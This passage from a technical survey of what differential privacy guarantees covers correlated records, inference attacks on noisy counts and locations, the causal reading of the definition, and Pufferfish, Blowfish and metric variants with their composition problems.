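The second half considers an observer who is certain that the database is one of two neighbours, x or y, and thinks them equally likely. In Game i, where i is the person whose record differs, the mechanism receives the same input in both cases, so the observer's posterior probability for each database stays at one half. Semantic privacy at ε/2 then keeps both probabilities in Game 0 between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. The ratio of P(s | x) to P(s | y) is therefore at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is less than e^(3ε) for ε up to 0.45.

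Neither half bounds the distance between the prior and the posterior. Suppose the smoking study follows 10,000 smokers, including Alice, and publishes the number with lung disease at ε = 0.1. The insurer considers two hypotheses equally likely, that 2 per cent of smokers get the disease or that 20 per cent do, with smokers' outcomes independent under each. Its prior for Alice is the average, 11 per cent. The true count will be near 200 or near 2,000, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 is too small to hide which. Say the published count is near 2,000.

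| The insurer's probability that Alice has lung disease | |
|---|---|
| Before the study | 11% |
| After the study, with a default value in place of Alice's record | about 20% |
| After the study, with Alice's record | about 20% |

Kasiviswanathan and Smith's theorem limits the gap between the last two rows to 10.5 percentage points. For a typical count the actual gap is below one point. Dalenius's definition compares the first row with the last, and between those rows the insurer's odds double, although e^ε is only 1.105. They would have doubled even if Alice had refused to take part.

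Kasiviswanathan and Smith call the two approaches *posterior-to-posterior* and *prior-to-posterior*. They chose the first because, by Dwork and Naor's theorem, no release that provides nontrivial information can meet a prior-to-posterior bound for all priors. Such a bound is possible only for a restricted set of priors, as in the informed-observer result. A posterior-to-posterior bound needs no such restriction, but it covers only the effect of one record.

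The theorem also extends to the looser version of differential privacy that allows an additive error δ, and gives a guide to how small δ should be. If δ is less than about ε²/n, then with probability at least 1 − 4√(nδ) the two posteriors are within e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) of each other. For a million people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−10, the distance is at most 0.37, with at most a 4 per cent chance that this bound fails. These bounds are much weaker than in the strict case, though the true distance may be smaller.

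In 2010, Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou proposed a third way to interpret the condition. Suppose an observer who knows the distribution of the data tests whether Ruth's record has one value or another. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the chance of correctly detecting the second value is at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm. At ε = 0.1, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate correctly detects the second value at most about 5.5 per cent of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider this guarantee reasonable but hard to interpret. A nearly identical guarantee holds for the mechanism from the previous section that publishes one random person's record in full, since the chance that the record is Ruth's is only 1/n.

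The posterior-to-posterior theorem has no such requirement, but it depends on its choice of baseline. In Game i the mechanism ignores Alice's record but still uses everyone else's, including her relatives' and housemates', which may reveal a good deal about her. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala based their 2011 objection to differential privacy on this point.

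## Correlated records and the cost of protecting every pair, 2011–2020

"No free lunch in data privacy" (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) illustrates the objection with a man called Bob, whose record contains a secret attribute with one of the values 1, 2, …, k. If Bob's value is j, the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. In the example, a hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1.

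The noise has scale 10. An observer who knows how Bob's attribute corresponds to the count can round the published figure to the nearest 10,000 and recover j. This fails only if the noise exceeds 5,000 in magnitude, which has probability e^−500, or about 10^−217.

The release is still 0.1-differentially private. A database in which Bob's value is 3 differs from one in which it is 4 in 10,000 patients' records, so the path argument allows the probability of an output to differ between them by a factor of up to about e^1000. Withdrawing his record would barely protect Bob, because deleting it changes the count by at most 1. The informed observer of the 2006 theorem, who knows every record but Bob's, would learn almost nothing from the release, but only because that observer could already have counted the cancer patients.

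One person's secret is rarely so closely correlated with the records of 10,000 strangers, but correlations within a household can be strong. If a contagious disease infects either all ten members of Bob's family or none of them, a differentially private count with ε = 0.1 can change the odds that Bob is ill by a factor of up to e^(10 × 0.1), about 2.7. Someone who took ε as a limit on what the count reveals about Bob would have expected a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105.

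### Free-lunch privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also wrote down a condition that does protect Bob, which they called *free-lunch privacy*. A mechanism satisfies it at ε if, for any two databases D and D′, however many records they differ in, and any set S of outputs,

P(S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(S | D′).

This is the all-pairs condition with whole databases as the states. At ε = 0.1, it stops any release from changing the odds between two values of Bob's attribute by more than about 10.5 per cent. Kifer and Machanavajjhala did not recommend it, but used it to show how much usefulness a release would lose if it protected people without assumptions about the data.

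Suppose e^ε = 3 and an observer thinks "nobody is ill" and "everybody is ill" are equally likely and rules out everything in between. The observer's probability for either state can then rise to at most 3/4, so the observer's best guess is right at most 3/4 of the time. This limit is the same however many people there are.

A differentially private count at the same ε has Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3, about 0.91. If the observer guesses "everybody" when the published count is above half the population, the guess is wrong with probability ½ · 3^(−n/2) for n people. This is 29 per cent for one person, 0.2 per cent for ten people, and about 10^−239 for a thousand. To satisfy free-lunch privacy with the Laplace mechanism, an agency would have to scale the noise to the whole population, about 910 for a thousand people, and the probability of a wrong guess would return to 29 per cent.

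The limit also applies to scientific hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "smoking causes cancer" only makes some databases likelier than others, and the all-pairs condition carries over from single databases to averages over them. Someone who initially gives this hypothesis a 50 per cent probability can therefore end at 75 per cent at most, whether the study followed a hundred smokers or a million.

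Free-lunch privacy limits what anyone can learn about a population only if the agency applies it to the whole population's data at once. Suppose each of a thousand people flips coins as Ruth and Omar did. If each person is treated as a database of one, every report satisfies the all-pairs condition at ln 3. But about 250 of the reports will be 1s if nobody is ill and about 750 if everybody is, so the reports together reveal which is the case. Treated as one release about a database of a thousand people, they satisfy the all-pairs condition only at 1,000 · ln 3.

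### Which priors each condition covers

Bob's secret escapes because of the observer's prior, in which his attribute and the other records go together. Each of the two conditions is equivalent to a promise of per-person inferential privacy, and the promises differ only in the priors they cover:

- A mechanism satisfies the neighbouring-pairs condition at ε if and only if it satisfies the per-person bound at ε, for every person, under every *independent* prior.
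- A mechanism satisfies the all-pairs condition on databases at ε if and only if it satisfies the per-person bound at ε, for every person, under *every* prior.

To prove both, let v and v′ be two values of Ruth's record, and let z stand for everybody else's records. Under any prior,

P(s | v) = Σ_z P(z | v) · P(s | v, z).

If the prior is independent, then P(z | v) = P(z), so the weights are the same for v and v′. The neighbouring-pairs condition gives P(s | v, z) ≤ e^ε · P(s | v′, z) for each z. Summing over z with these weights gives P(s | v) ≤ e^ε · P(s | v′), which is the per-person bound.

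For the converse, take any two neighbouring databases (v, z) and (v′, z). Choose the independent prior under which Ruth's record is v or v′ with probability close to ½ each, and every other person's record agrees with z with probability 1 − η. As η shrinks to zero, the prior concentrates on the two databases, P(s | v) tends to P(s | v, z), and P(s | v′) tends to P(s | v′, z). The per-person bound holds for every η, so it holds in the limit, where it is the neighbouring-pairs inequality. ∎

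Now allow any prior. The weights P(z | v) and P(z | v′) may differ completely, but under the all-pairs condition every P(s | v, z) lies within a factor of e^ε of every P(s | v′, z′), so any average of the one kind lies within e^ε of any average of the other. For the converse, take any two different databases x and y. They differ in at least one person's record; say it is Ruth's. Put weight (1 − η)/2 on each of x and y, and spread η over all the other databases. As η shrinks, learning Ruth's record comes to the same thing as learning which database is the real one, and her per-person bound turns into the bound on x and y. ∎

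The prior in the second converse is a larger version of the twins example, and Bob's prior is similar. The published version of this equivalence is in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), which measures what an output reveals about each record and shows that free-lunch privacy bounds this measure under every distribution of the data. Its proofs also use distributions that become more concentrated at each step. An observer who is very unsure about the whole database can learn noticeably less than ε suggests.

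Bin Yang and co-authors proved a version of the independent case in 2015. (The independence has to be complete. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, require only that any two records be independent given all the others. Identical triplets pass that test, since the third triplet's record already settles the other two, and yet their per-person bound is 3ε.)

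Protecting a single person against every prior restricts a signal nearly as much as protecting everyone. Suppose only Ruth has the per-person bound under every prior. By the proof above, a signal's probabilities under any two databases that disagree about Ruth are within a factor of e^ε of each other. Two databases that agree about her are each within e^ε of a third that disagrees with both, so they are within e^(2ε) of each other. At e^ε = 3, if two databases have the same entry for Ruth but everyone else is healthy in one and ill in the other, no observer could tell them apart with better than 9/10 accuracy.

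Assuming an independent prior excludes any observer who knows about twins, families or infections, and also any observer who is unsure about the population. The insurer from the smoking study, for example, did not know whether 2 or 20 per cent of smokers get lung disease, so its beliefs about different smokers' outcomes are correlated. Considering the two rates equally likely, it puts the chance that two given smokers both fall ill at ½ · (0.02² + 0.2²), about 2 per cent, while independence at the average rate of 11 per cent would give 1.2 per cent. Hearing that one smoker is ill raises its probability for another from 11 to about 18 per cent. An observer has an independent prior only if nothing more they could learn about the population would help them make inferences about Ruth, and this is true of hardly anyone who reads a statistic.

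### Predicting occupations from noisy counts

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested how much such an observer can gain from ordinary data, using a census-like survey of 30,718 American adults and a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users, both public. The observer knows ordinary facts about a person, such as sex, education and working hours, and tries to predict a fact that counts as private.

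The method needs only counts. For each pair of an occupation and a value of a known attribute (say, "sales" and "female"), the data owner publishes how many people have both, with noise. Each person appears once in the table for each attribute, so with m known attributes the sensitivity is m and the noise has scale m/ε. From these counts the observer estimates how common each occupation s is, and how common each attribute value tᵢ is within it. The prediction is the occupation that maximises

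Pr[s] · Pr[t₁ | s] · Pr[t₂ | s] · … · Pr[t_m | s].

This is a *naive Bayes* classifier, one of the simplest prediction methods. It treats the known attributes as unrelated to one another within each occupation.

Cormode used the accuracy of always guessing the most common value as a baseline. Because the classifier also gives a probability with each prediction, Cormode could count the people whose predicted value had a probability above 80 per cent.

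| Data and private fact | Possible values | Share with the commonest value | People with a prediction above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, occupation | 14 | 13% | about 1% |
| Adults, marital status | 7 | 45% | 25% |
| Internet users, income | 9 | 18% | 3% |
| Internet users, occupation | 5 | 23% | 17% |

In some tests, up to 85 per cent of the confident predictions were correct. Accuracy over everyone fell only gradually as the noise grew, and on the adult data the classifier still beat the baseline at ε = 0.01. With five known attributes and ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 50, which is large compared with one person but small compared with the roughly 1,100 people who, on average, share a combination of sex and occupation in the adult survey.

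For the adult survey, Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose records had been left out of the counts. It was about as accurate on them as on everyone else. Differential privacy cannot prevent such inferences, because the predictions would have been nearly the same if any one person had stayed out. Cormode acknowledges this but still calls the inference a disclosure in Dalenius's sense.

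Cormode then ran a similar classifier against an older method of anonymisation, which puts people into groups of l and publishes each group's private values without saying whose is whose. Daniel Kifer had shown in 2009 that the published groups contain enough information to train a classifier, and many people took this as a reason to use only differential privacy. With groups of seven, Cormode found that Kifer's attack predicted occupations with less than 30 per cent accuracy and did less well than the classifier built from differentially private counts. Anyone who rejects grouping because of this one attack should, by the same logic, reject differential privacy. (Grouping has other weaknesses, which Cormode acknowledges.)

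### An argument from privacy law

Cormode left open how seriously to take such inferences. Wang and colleagues argued in 2012 that existing law already settles the question. In their example, an observer knows that Alice is a woman living in a certain postcode and that she has a record in a hospital database. The observer asks how many women from that postcode are in the database, and how many of them have HIV. If the answers are 100 and 99, the observer infers a 99 per cent probability that Alice has HIV. In their view, publishing these answers would breach Canada's Privacy Act, because they disclose Alice's disease with high accuracy. They make this legal claim in a single sentence, without quoting the Act.

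Differential privacy does not prevent the inference in a large group. Wang and colleagues calculate that with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 on each count, the ratio of the two noisy answers is on average 1.02 times the true ratio for a group of 100, and 1.0002 times for a group of 1,000. They call the variance small in both cases, but this is only right for the larger group. By their formula, the noisy ratio has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for 100 women and 2 points for 1,000. The noise therefore gives Alice real protection in a postcode with 100 patients, but almost none in one with 1,000.

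The standard answer is that Alice has no control over what other people's records reveal. In 2005 Avrim Blum, Dwork, McSherry and Nissim compared such a person to someone who withdraws to a cave on a mountaintop, since an analyst can still learn about that person from everybody else. Wang and colleagues reply that the hospital, unlike Alice, has full control over what it publishes, and that she gave it her data because she trusted it to protect her.

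Wang and colleagues limit the posterior probability itself, with a lower limit for more sensitive diseases. The duty then concerns what readers end up believing about Alice rather than the effect of her record. This does separate Bob from the smokers. Bob's attribute becomes practically certain, which breaks any limit short of 100 per cent, whereas a smoker whose risk of lung disease rises from 11 to 20 per cent stays well under a limit of, say, 50. But if the limit for an illness were below 99 per cent, the same rule would forbid a hospital to report that 99 per cent of people with some gene develop it, even though doctors and patients would badly need to know that.

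### Friends' locations

In *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016) studied the kind of correlation that Kifer and Machanavajjhala had in mind, between people who know each other. They used data from Gowalla, a social network on which people reported their locations. The data covered 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 98,802 location reports and 47,502 friendships. Friends tended to visit places near each other.

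They represented each user by the coordinates of the user's six most visited places, grouped the users into eight clusters, and published the cluster centres with Laplace noise. The attacker wants to find one user's places and already has the records of the other 6,968. For each candidate location, the attacker multiplies the likelihood of the published centres if the candidate were right by a prior probability for the candidate. In the plain attack, the prior is the share of other users found in that part of the map. The attack with friendships gives extra weight to the parts of the map near the user's friends.

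Liu and colleagues measured the leak as the fall in the attacker's uncertainty from an initial 8.38 bits. They proved that this leak is at most ε for an attacker who ignores friendships, but it exceeded ε for the attacker who used them. An attacker who used friendships and had only 3,500 of the other records learned more than one who had all 6,968 but ignored friendships. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack violates the guarantees of differential privacy.

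That conclusion does not follow, at least for the attacker who has all the other records. The informed-observer theorem covers exactly this attacker, however the records are correlated. Once the attacker has seen the friends' records, the release can change the odds between two locations by a factor of at most e^ε. The 8.38 bits are measured from a prior that ignores friendships, so they include whatever the friends' records reveal on their own.

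Mittal presented the attack to a wider readership in a blog post, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, and Frank McSherry asked in the comments why the leak should be zero at ε = 0. Liu answered that it is zero only for the attacker who ignores friendships. It is above zero for the attacker who uses them, because knowing the friendships reveals something by itself. A release at ε = 0 is pure noise, so none of that leak can come from the release. The experiment shows convincingly that friends' locations reveal information about a person, but not how much the noisy cluster centres add. An attacker with only half the records is a fairer test, because differential privacy guarantees no e^ε limit against that attacker, but the leak already present at ε = 0 inflates that result too.

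The same paper illustrates the effect of correlation with a small example. Let one person's number be uniform between 0 and 1, and let a second person's number be half of the first plus half of an independent uniform number. A mechanism publishes the sum of the two with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Moving the first number from 0 to 1 raises the sum by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through the second person, so the odds ratio can reach e^(1.5ε). The exponent is halfway between the ε of independent records and the 2ε of twins. The calculation averages over the second number, so it applies to an observer who does not know that number.

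### Data from a person and data about a person

McSherry, one of the four inventors of differential privacy, objected mainly to the paper's statement that differentially private mechanisms "assume" independent records in order to provide their guarantees. He wrote in the comments that they make no such assumption. Differential privacy guarantees that no disclosure happens because a person took part, however the records are related. Independence is necessary for a stronger guarantee, that something stays secret even when the person it concerns could not keep it secret by withholding data. In his terms, the definition conceals data *from* a person but not data *about* a person.

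He also doubted that the stronger guarantee should be called privacy. Under that guarantee, a finding that smoking is harmful would count as a breach of every smoker's privacy, even though the finding would be the same without any one smoker's data. The keynote presentation *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* adds that such findings are what people want to learn from data.

Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data a person usually cannot keep a secret by staying out of the database. Removing one's genome may not be enough if a close relative's is still there. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples*, a 2020 study of genomic databases, supports this: it used relatives' genomes to infer people's genomic data from differentially private results. Mittal worried that engineers apply differential privacy to such data as a black box, and that users then get less protection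 than they expect. McSherry accepted the point about relatives. He called it a fun ethical question whether a person has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect the secrecy of a genome they partly share.

McSherry makes two arguments, and only the second applies to Bob. The first is that the purpose of statistics is to learn facts about populations. This applies to the smoking study but not to Bob, because readers learn nothing general by working out j from the count of cancer patients. The second is that no one should blame a release for what it would have revealed without the person's data. This applies to both cases, because the count reveals j whether or not Bob is in the file. Someone who finds the smoking study harmless but Bob's exposure troubling therefore agrees with McSherry only about population facts, and needs another reason to accept the definition in Bob's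 case.

Suppose a release counted as private whenever someone could have produced much the same output from everybody else's records. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, shows that a definition along these lines fails on strongly correlated data: when every record has a duplicate, publishing the entire database counts as private, because each record can be recovered from its duplicate. Differential privacy avoids this because it also compares databases that could never occur. If Ruth and her twin each have a one-bit record and the two always agree, the database 10 is impossible, but differential privacy still requires the release to behave similarly on 11 and 10. Publishing the database exactly violates this requirement at every ε.

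### The causal reading

Tschantz, Sen and Datta, who published their paper in 2020 after circulating it for three years, traced the dispute to an ambiguity in the usual one-line summary of differential privacy, that changing one person's data changes the probabilities of the outputs only a little. "Changing" can mean conditioning, in which an observer learns the value of Ada's record and updates on it, or intervention, in which someone sets her record to a value and leaves everything else unchanged. Judea Pearl writes do(D = d) for setting D to d.

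In formulas, with v as the value of Ada's record and z as everybody else's records, the two readings are

P(s | v) = Σ_z P(z | v) · P(s | v, z),

P(s | do(v)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(s | v, z).

The probability of an output given that Ada's record is v and its probability when her record is set to v are both weighted averages over the other people's records, and they differ only in the weights. Learning Ada's record tells the observer something about her relatives' records, so the weights change with v. Overwriting her record in the file leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the weights do not depend on v, just as under an independent prior. The proof for independent priors therefore applies unchanged, without assuming independence. For every ε, a mechanism is ε-differentially private if and only if, for every distribution of the data and every person, setting that person's record to a different value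 changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

Their example is Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that Byron always inherits Ada's status, that one person in ten has the disease, and that Ada and Byron each report with Ruth and Omar's coin flips, so that e^ε = 3. The table gives the probability that both report 1.

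| What happens | Value 1 | Value 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer learns Ada's record | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| Someone overwrites Ada's record | 0.225 | 0.075 | 3 |
| Ada's health itself changes | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| Byron's health itself changes | 0.225 | 0.075 | 3 |

Ada's health affects the output through her own record and her son's, while Byron's health affects it only through his own. Tschantz and colleagues therefore say that differential privacy limits the effect of the record a person hands in to a factor of e^ε, not the effect of the person's health or any other attribute. Their definitions make McSherry's distinction between "from" and "about" exact.

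The distinction between a causal guarantee and a guarantee about what observers learn also explains why papers disagree about whether differential privacy has hidden assumptions. Some say that it assumes independent records, and others that it assumes an observer who knows every record but one. The causal guarantee needs neither assumption, but either one is enough to turn it into a guarantee about what observers learn. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) still holds that the original definition is only meaningful for independent records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) reports the more defensible concern that differential privacy may protect people too little when records are correlated.

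In the smoking study, the insurer's probability for a count near 2,000 is 0.91 if it learns that Alice is ill and 0.45 if it learns that she is healthy. The ratio of 2 matches the doubling of the insurer's odds that Alice is ill. Yet overwriting Alice's record changes the count by at most 1 and leaves the probability of a count near 2,000 at 0.5. Alice's health and the count are associated because the rate of disease among smokers affects both her lungs and everyone else's records.

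For Bob, overwriting the record also does almost nothing, and an observer who learns j knows the count to within a few dozen. The effect of changing the attribute itself depends on why it tracks the count, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example doesn't specify. If j is the number of contaminated batches that Bob's factory shipped, and each batch gave 10,000 people cancer, then the attribute causes the count, and health authorities collect such data to find things like j. Alternatively, a third factor could drive both, as in the smoking study. The observer can read off j in either case, and the definition treats the two cases alike because it is about Bob's record.

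The 10,000 records might also be in some sense Bob's own, for example because a device he wears files a new one every few minutes. The mistake would then be in the choice of neighbours. Tschantz and colleagues recommend stating which variables have a bounded effect, since papers differ on what counts as one person's data. If two databases are neighbours whenever they differ only in what Bob contributed, a count of such records has a sensitivity in the thousands, and the hospital has to add enough noise to hide all of them.

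## Choosing which pairs and which priors to protect, 2012–2026

Under the neighbouring-pairs condition a hospital can give away Bob's secret, and under the all-pairs condition it cannot publish a useful count of its cancer patients. In 2012, a year after raising that objection, Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, proposed that whoever publishes the data should choose a condition in between. The data owner draws up three lists:

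- secrets, which are facts about the data that the owner wants to hide, such as "Bob has cancer";
- secret pairs, which are pairs of mutually exclusive secrets that observers should not be able to tell apart;
- priors over the whole database, one for each kind of observer the owner wants to guard against.

A mechanism satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every prior θ on the list, every secret pair (s, s′) in which θ gives both secrets a positive probability, and every output w,

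e^−ε ≤ P(w | s, θ) / P(w | s′, θ) ≤ e^ε.

By Bayes' rule, the middle term is the odds ratio of the two secrets. P(w | s, θ) averages over all databases in which s is true, with weights from θ, so the prior matters here as it did for Ruth and her twin. Ghosh and Kleinberg's per-person inferential privacy is the special case in which each pair consists of two possible values of one person's record.

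If the owner lists the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but not the pair "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy", a release may reveal that Bob is ill but can hardly change the odds between the two diseases. To hide Bob's salary to within $10,000, the owner can pair each $20,000 range with the next one up.

The list of priors can matter more than the list of pairs. In another example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, students take an oral exam in the order of their ID numbers, and the database records who has taken it. With 200 students, only 201 databases are possible. The school publishes the number of students who have finished, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. This is 0.1-differentially private, because one student's entry changes the count by 1. But if an observer considers all 201 databases equally likely and the published count is 0, the odds that student 200 is still waiting rise by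 a factor of about 25 million, because that student has finished only if the true count is 200.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala require protection under every prior that treats the students as independent apart from the known order. They show that Pufferfish privacy then becomes the all-pairs condition on the 201 databases, which rules out releasing any informative count.

### Blowfish: a graph over the values of a record

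Listing probability distributions is hard for people who are not privacy experts. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) replaces the list with a *policy*. The data owner draws a graph over the values a record can take, connecting those that observers should not be able to tell apart, and may add facts about the database that are already public.

Without public facts, a mechanism satisfies ε-Blowfish privacy if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, where the two values of that record are joined in the graph, and for every set S of outputs,

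P(S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(S | D′).

The path argument gives a bound of kε for two values k steps apart. If no path joins two values, a release may reveal which of them is true.

Suppose salaries lie between 0 and $200,000, and the graph joins any two that are at most $10,000 apart. Moving a record along one edge changes the total payroll by at most $10,000, compared with $200,000 for an arbitrary change, so the payroll needs only a twentieth of the noise that differential privacy requires. However, protection is weaker between salaries that are further apart. At ε = 0.1, a release can change the odds between a salary of $50,000 and one of $150,000, ten steps apart, by a factor of up to e, about 2.7, while differential privacy would allow at most 1.105.

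He and colleagues tested such policies on *k-means clustering*, which sorts points into groups around k centres. On three data sets, one of them the locations of 193,563 tweets, differentially private noise raised the error to as much as 100 times its level without noise, while some Blowfish policies kept it below 5 times that level. One policy for the tweets protected only pairs of locations inside the same grid cell of about 30 square kilometres, so the clustering needed no noise. But the data were already rounded to those cells, so the policy protected nothing in them.

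The list of public facts, by contrast, adds protection. Suppose an agency has already published the exact totals for categories 1 and 2 together, 2 and 3 together, and so on through a table of 1,024 categories. It then publishes all 1,024 counts with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of about 14. An observer can use the totals to turn every noisy count into a separate estimate of the first count. The average of these estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the noise hides very little. If the policy lists the totals, two databases can be neighbours only if both agree with them. Neighbours may then differ in many records, and the noise must hide the whole difference.

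With no public facts, He and colleagues show that Blowfish privacy is equivalent to Pufferfish privacy with the same pairs and all independent priors. With public facts, they prove that Pufferfish privacy implies Blowfish privacy if the priors are independent apart from those facts, and they conjecture the converse. The exam is a counterexample, so the conjecture does not hold for all public facts. Two exam databases are Blowfish neighbours when one more student has finished in one than in the other. The noisy count therefore satisfies the Blowfish condition at 0.1, but it can change the odds for student 200 by a factor of 25 million.

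### Letting the bound grow with distance

A policy graph gives a distance between databases, as *Design of Policy-Aware Differentially Private Algorithms* (2014) points out. *Metric differential privacy* starts from the distance. Given any distance d between states, it requires for all states x and x′ and every set S of outputs that

P(S | x) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · P(S | x′).

Someone in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants has to reveal roughly where they are. Under local differential privacy, a report from the Eiffel Tower would have to look much like a report from London, so the list would be useless. In *Geo-Indistinguishability*, Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) therefore use distance on the map for d. At ε = 0.5 per kilometre, a report can change the odds between two places 1 km apart by a factor of at most 1.65, and between places 5 km apart by at most 12. For Paris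 and London, about 340 km apart, the limit is e^170, which is too large to matter in practice.

Their mechanism reports a random point whose density falls off exponentially with its distance from the true location x₀:

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε · d(x₀, x)).

The proof is the same as for the Laplace mechanism, because the triangle inequality also holds for distances on a map. At ε = 0.5 the reported point is on average 4 km from the true one. Andrés and colleagues also show that, despite the guarantee, an observer who knows only that someone is at an airport learns which airport it is from any useful report.

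The table gives the choices that turn each definition back into the two conditions.

| Definition | Neighbouring-pairs condition | All-pairs condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | Pairs: any two values of one person's record. Priors: all independent ones | The same pairs, with every prior |
| Blowfish | Lines between all values, no public facts | The same, for a database of one record |
| Metric | d = the number of records in which two states differ | d = 1 for any two different states |

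The previous section proved the Pufferfish row. Kifer and Machanavajjhala had already proved a version that also hides whether a person is in the data. They add that including even one correlated prior on the list breaks the equivalence with differential privacy, because some ε-differentially private mechanism then exceeds the ε bound for an observer with that prior. For the metric row, *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy* (Bailie and Gong, 2024) shows that when d counts steps in a graph, it is enough to check states one step apart, by the same path argument.

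### Scaling noise to the shift between two secrets

Pufferfish privacy is a condition, and for several years nobody had a general method for meeting it. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, supplied one, the *Wasserstein mechanism*. The Laplace mechanism scales its noise to the distance that the true answer can move when one record changes. Under Pufferfish privacy, each secret leaves the observer with a whole distribution of possible true answers, so the noise has to cover the distance between two distributions. The mechanism works as follows:

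1. Take a prior and a secret pair from the lists, and compute the distribution of the true answer given each of the two secrets.
2. Turn one distribution into the other by moving probability along the number line, in the way that keeps the longest move as short as possible. The length of that longest move is the *∞-Wasserstein distance*.
3. Do this for every prior and every pair, and let W be the largest distance found.
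4. Publish the true answer plus Laplace noise of scale W/ε.

Suppose four people live together, and the secret is whether one of them, Alice, has flu. The published figure is the number who are ill. Song and colleagues use a prior in which each of the four is equally likely to be among the ill.

| Number ill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
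| If Alice is healthy | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 |
| If Alice is ill | 0 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 |

To turn the "healthy" row into the "ill" row, the 0.2 at zero has to move. At most 0.075 of it can stop at 1, so the rest must move to 2 or beyond. No probability needs to move more than two steps, so W = 2 and the noise has scale 2/ε. Differential privacy would use a scale of 1/ε, which does not account for the contagion. Treating the household as a single record would require a scale of 4/ε.

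This much noise is enough because moving the true answer by at most W changes the noise density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε. Step 2 matches each portion of one distribution with an equal portion of the other at most W away, so the sums over all portions also differ by a factor of at most e^ε. When records are independent, the secret affects the answer through only one record, and the method reduces to the Laplace mechanism.

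Step 3 is the expensive one. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) judges that computing the distance for every pair will typically not be feasible in practice.

The guarantee also depends on having the right priors. Song and colleagues prove that an observer whose prior is not on the list still gets a bound of ε + 2Δ, where Δ measures how far that prior is from the nearest listed one. If, given any secret, the two priors' probabilities for every database are within a factor of 1.1 of each other, then 2Δ is at most 0.19. But Δ compares the probabilities of whole databases, so small disagreements about many people multiply. An observer who differs by 1 per cent on each of 999 independent records can differ by a factor of 1.01^999, about 21,000, on a whole database. The bound is then about ε + 20, which is too weak to offer any protection.

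### Repeated releases

When releases use independent noise, their epsilons add up under the neighbouring-pairs condition, as they did for the two hospitals' tables. They also add up under the all-pairs condition, under metric privacy and, as He and colleagues prove, under Blowfish, because each of these compares complete states.

This argument fails when the secret does not determine the full state. Suppose the database holds two independent fair bits, A and B, and the secret is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Publishing A leaves B a fair coin toss, so the observer's odds on the secret do not change and the release satisfies the bound at ε = 0. The same is true of publishing B, but anyone who sees both releases knows the secret. Both releases violate the two conditions on the full state, because publishing A exactly gives the databases 00 and 10 an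 infinite odds ratio.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala knew that Pufferfish privacy does not always compose, meaning that the guarantees for separate releases may not protect the secrets when the releases are combined. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, attribute its rare use in practice to this problem, and show that even repeating a single mechanism can remove all protection. In one example, a database holds three fair bits, each of them a secret, and the mechanism flips a coin. On heads, it publishes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₁ ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. On tails, it publishes x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃. Neither output changes the odds on any single bit. But the exclusive-or of the two heads values is x₂ ⊕ x₃, and combining this with the tails value gives x₁, from which the other two bits follow. An observer needs three runs on average to recover the whole database.

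Widening the list of priors to include similar ones does not prevent this. Suppose the observers on the list put Bob's chance of having blood group O between 40 and 60 per cent, whether or not he has cancer. A mechanism publishes two statements, "if Bob has cancer, his group is …" and "if he does not, his group is …". It truthfully completes the statement that applies to Bob and completes the other by a coin toss. One run satisfies the bound at ε = ln 1.5, about 0.41. In repeated runs only the coin-toss statement changes, which reveals Bob's diagnosis after three runs on average.

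Bai and colleagues then work out what a set of mechanisms must satisfy for their epsilons to add up over any number of runs. After many runs, almost all the probability of the results, given a secret, comes from the one database that fits them best, and the prior's weights no longer matter. From this they derive a necessary condition for finite sets of databases and outputs. For each secret pair (s, s′) and each database D in which s is true, there must be fixed weights β, adding up to 1, on the databases D′ in which s′ is true, such that every output w of every mechanism satisfies

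log P(w | D) ≤ ε + Σ β(D′) · log P(w | D′).

In the example with A and B, take D = 01, where the bits differ. The bits agree in the databases 00 and 11. Allowing the release of A requires all the weight to be on 00, which has the same A as D. Allowing the release of B requires all of it to be on 11, which has the same B as D. No single set of weights does both, so each release is allowed alone but the two are not allowed together.

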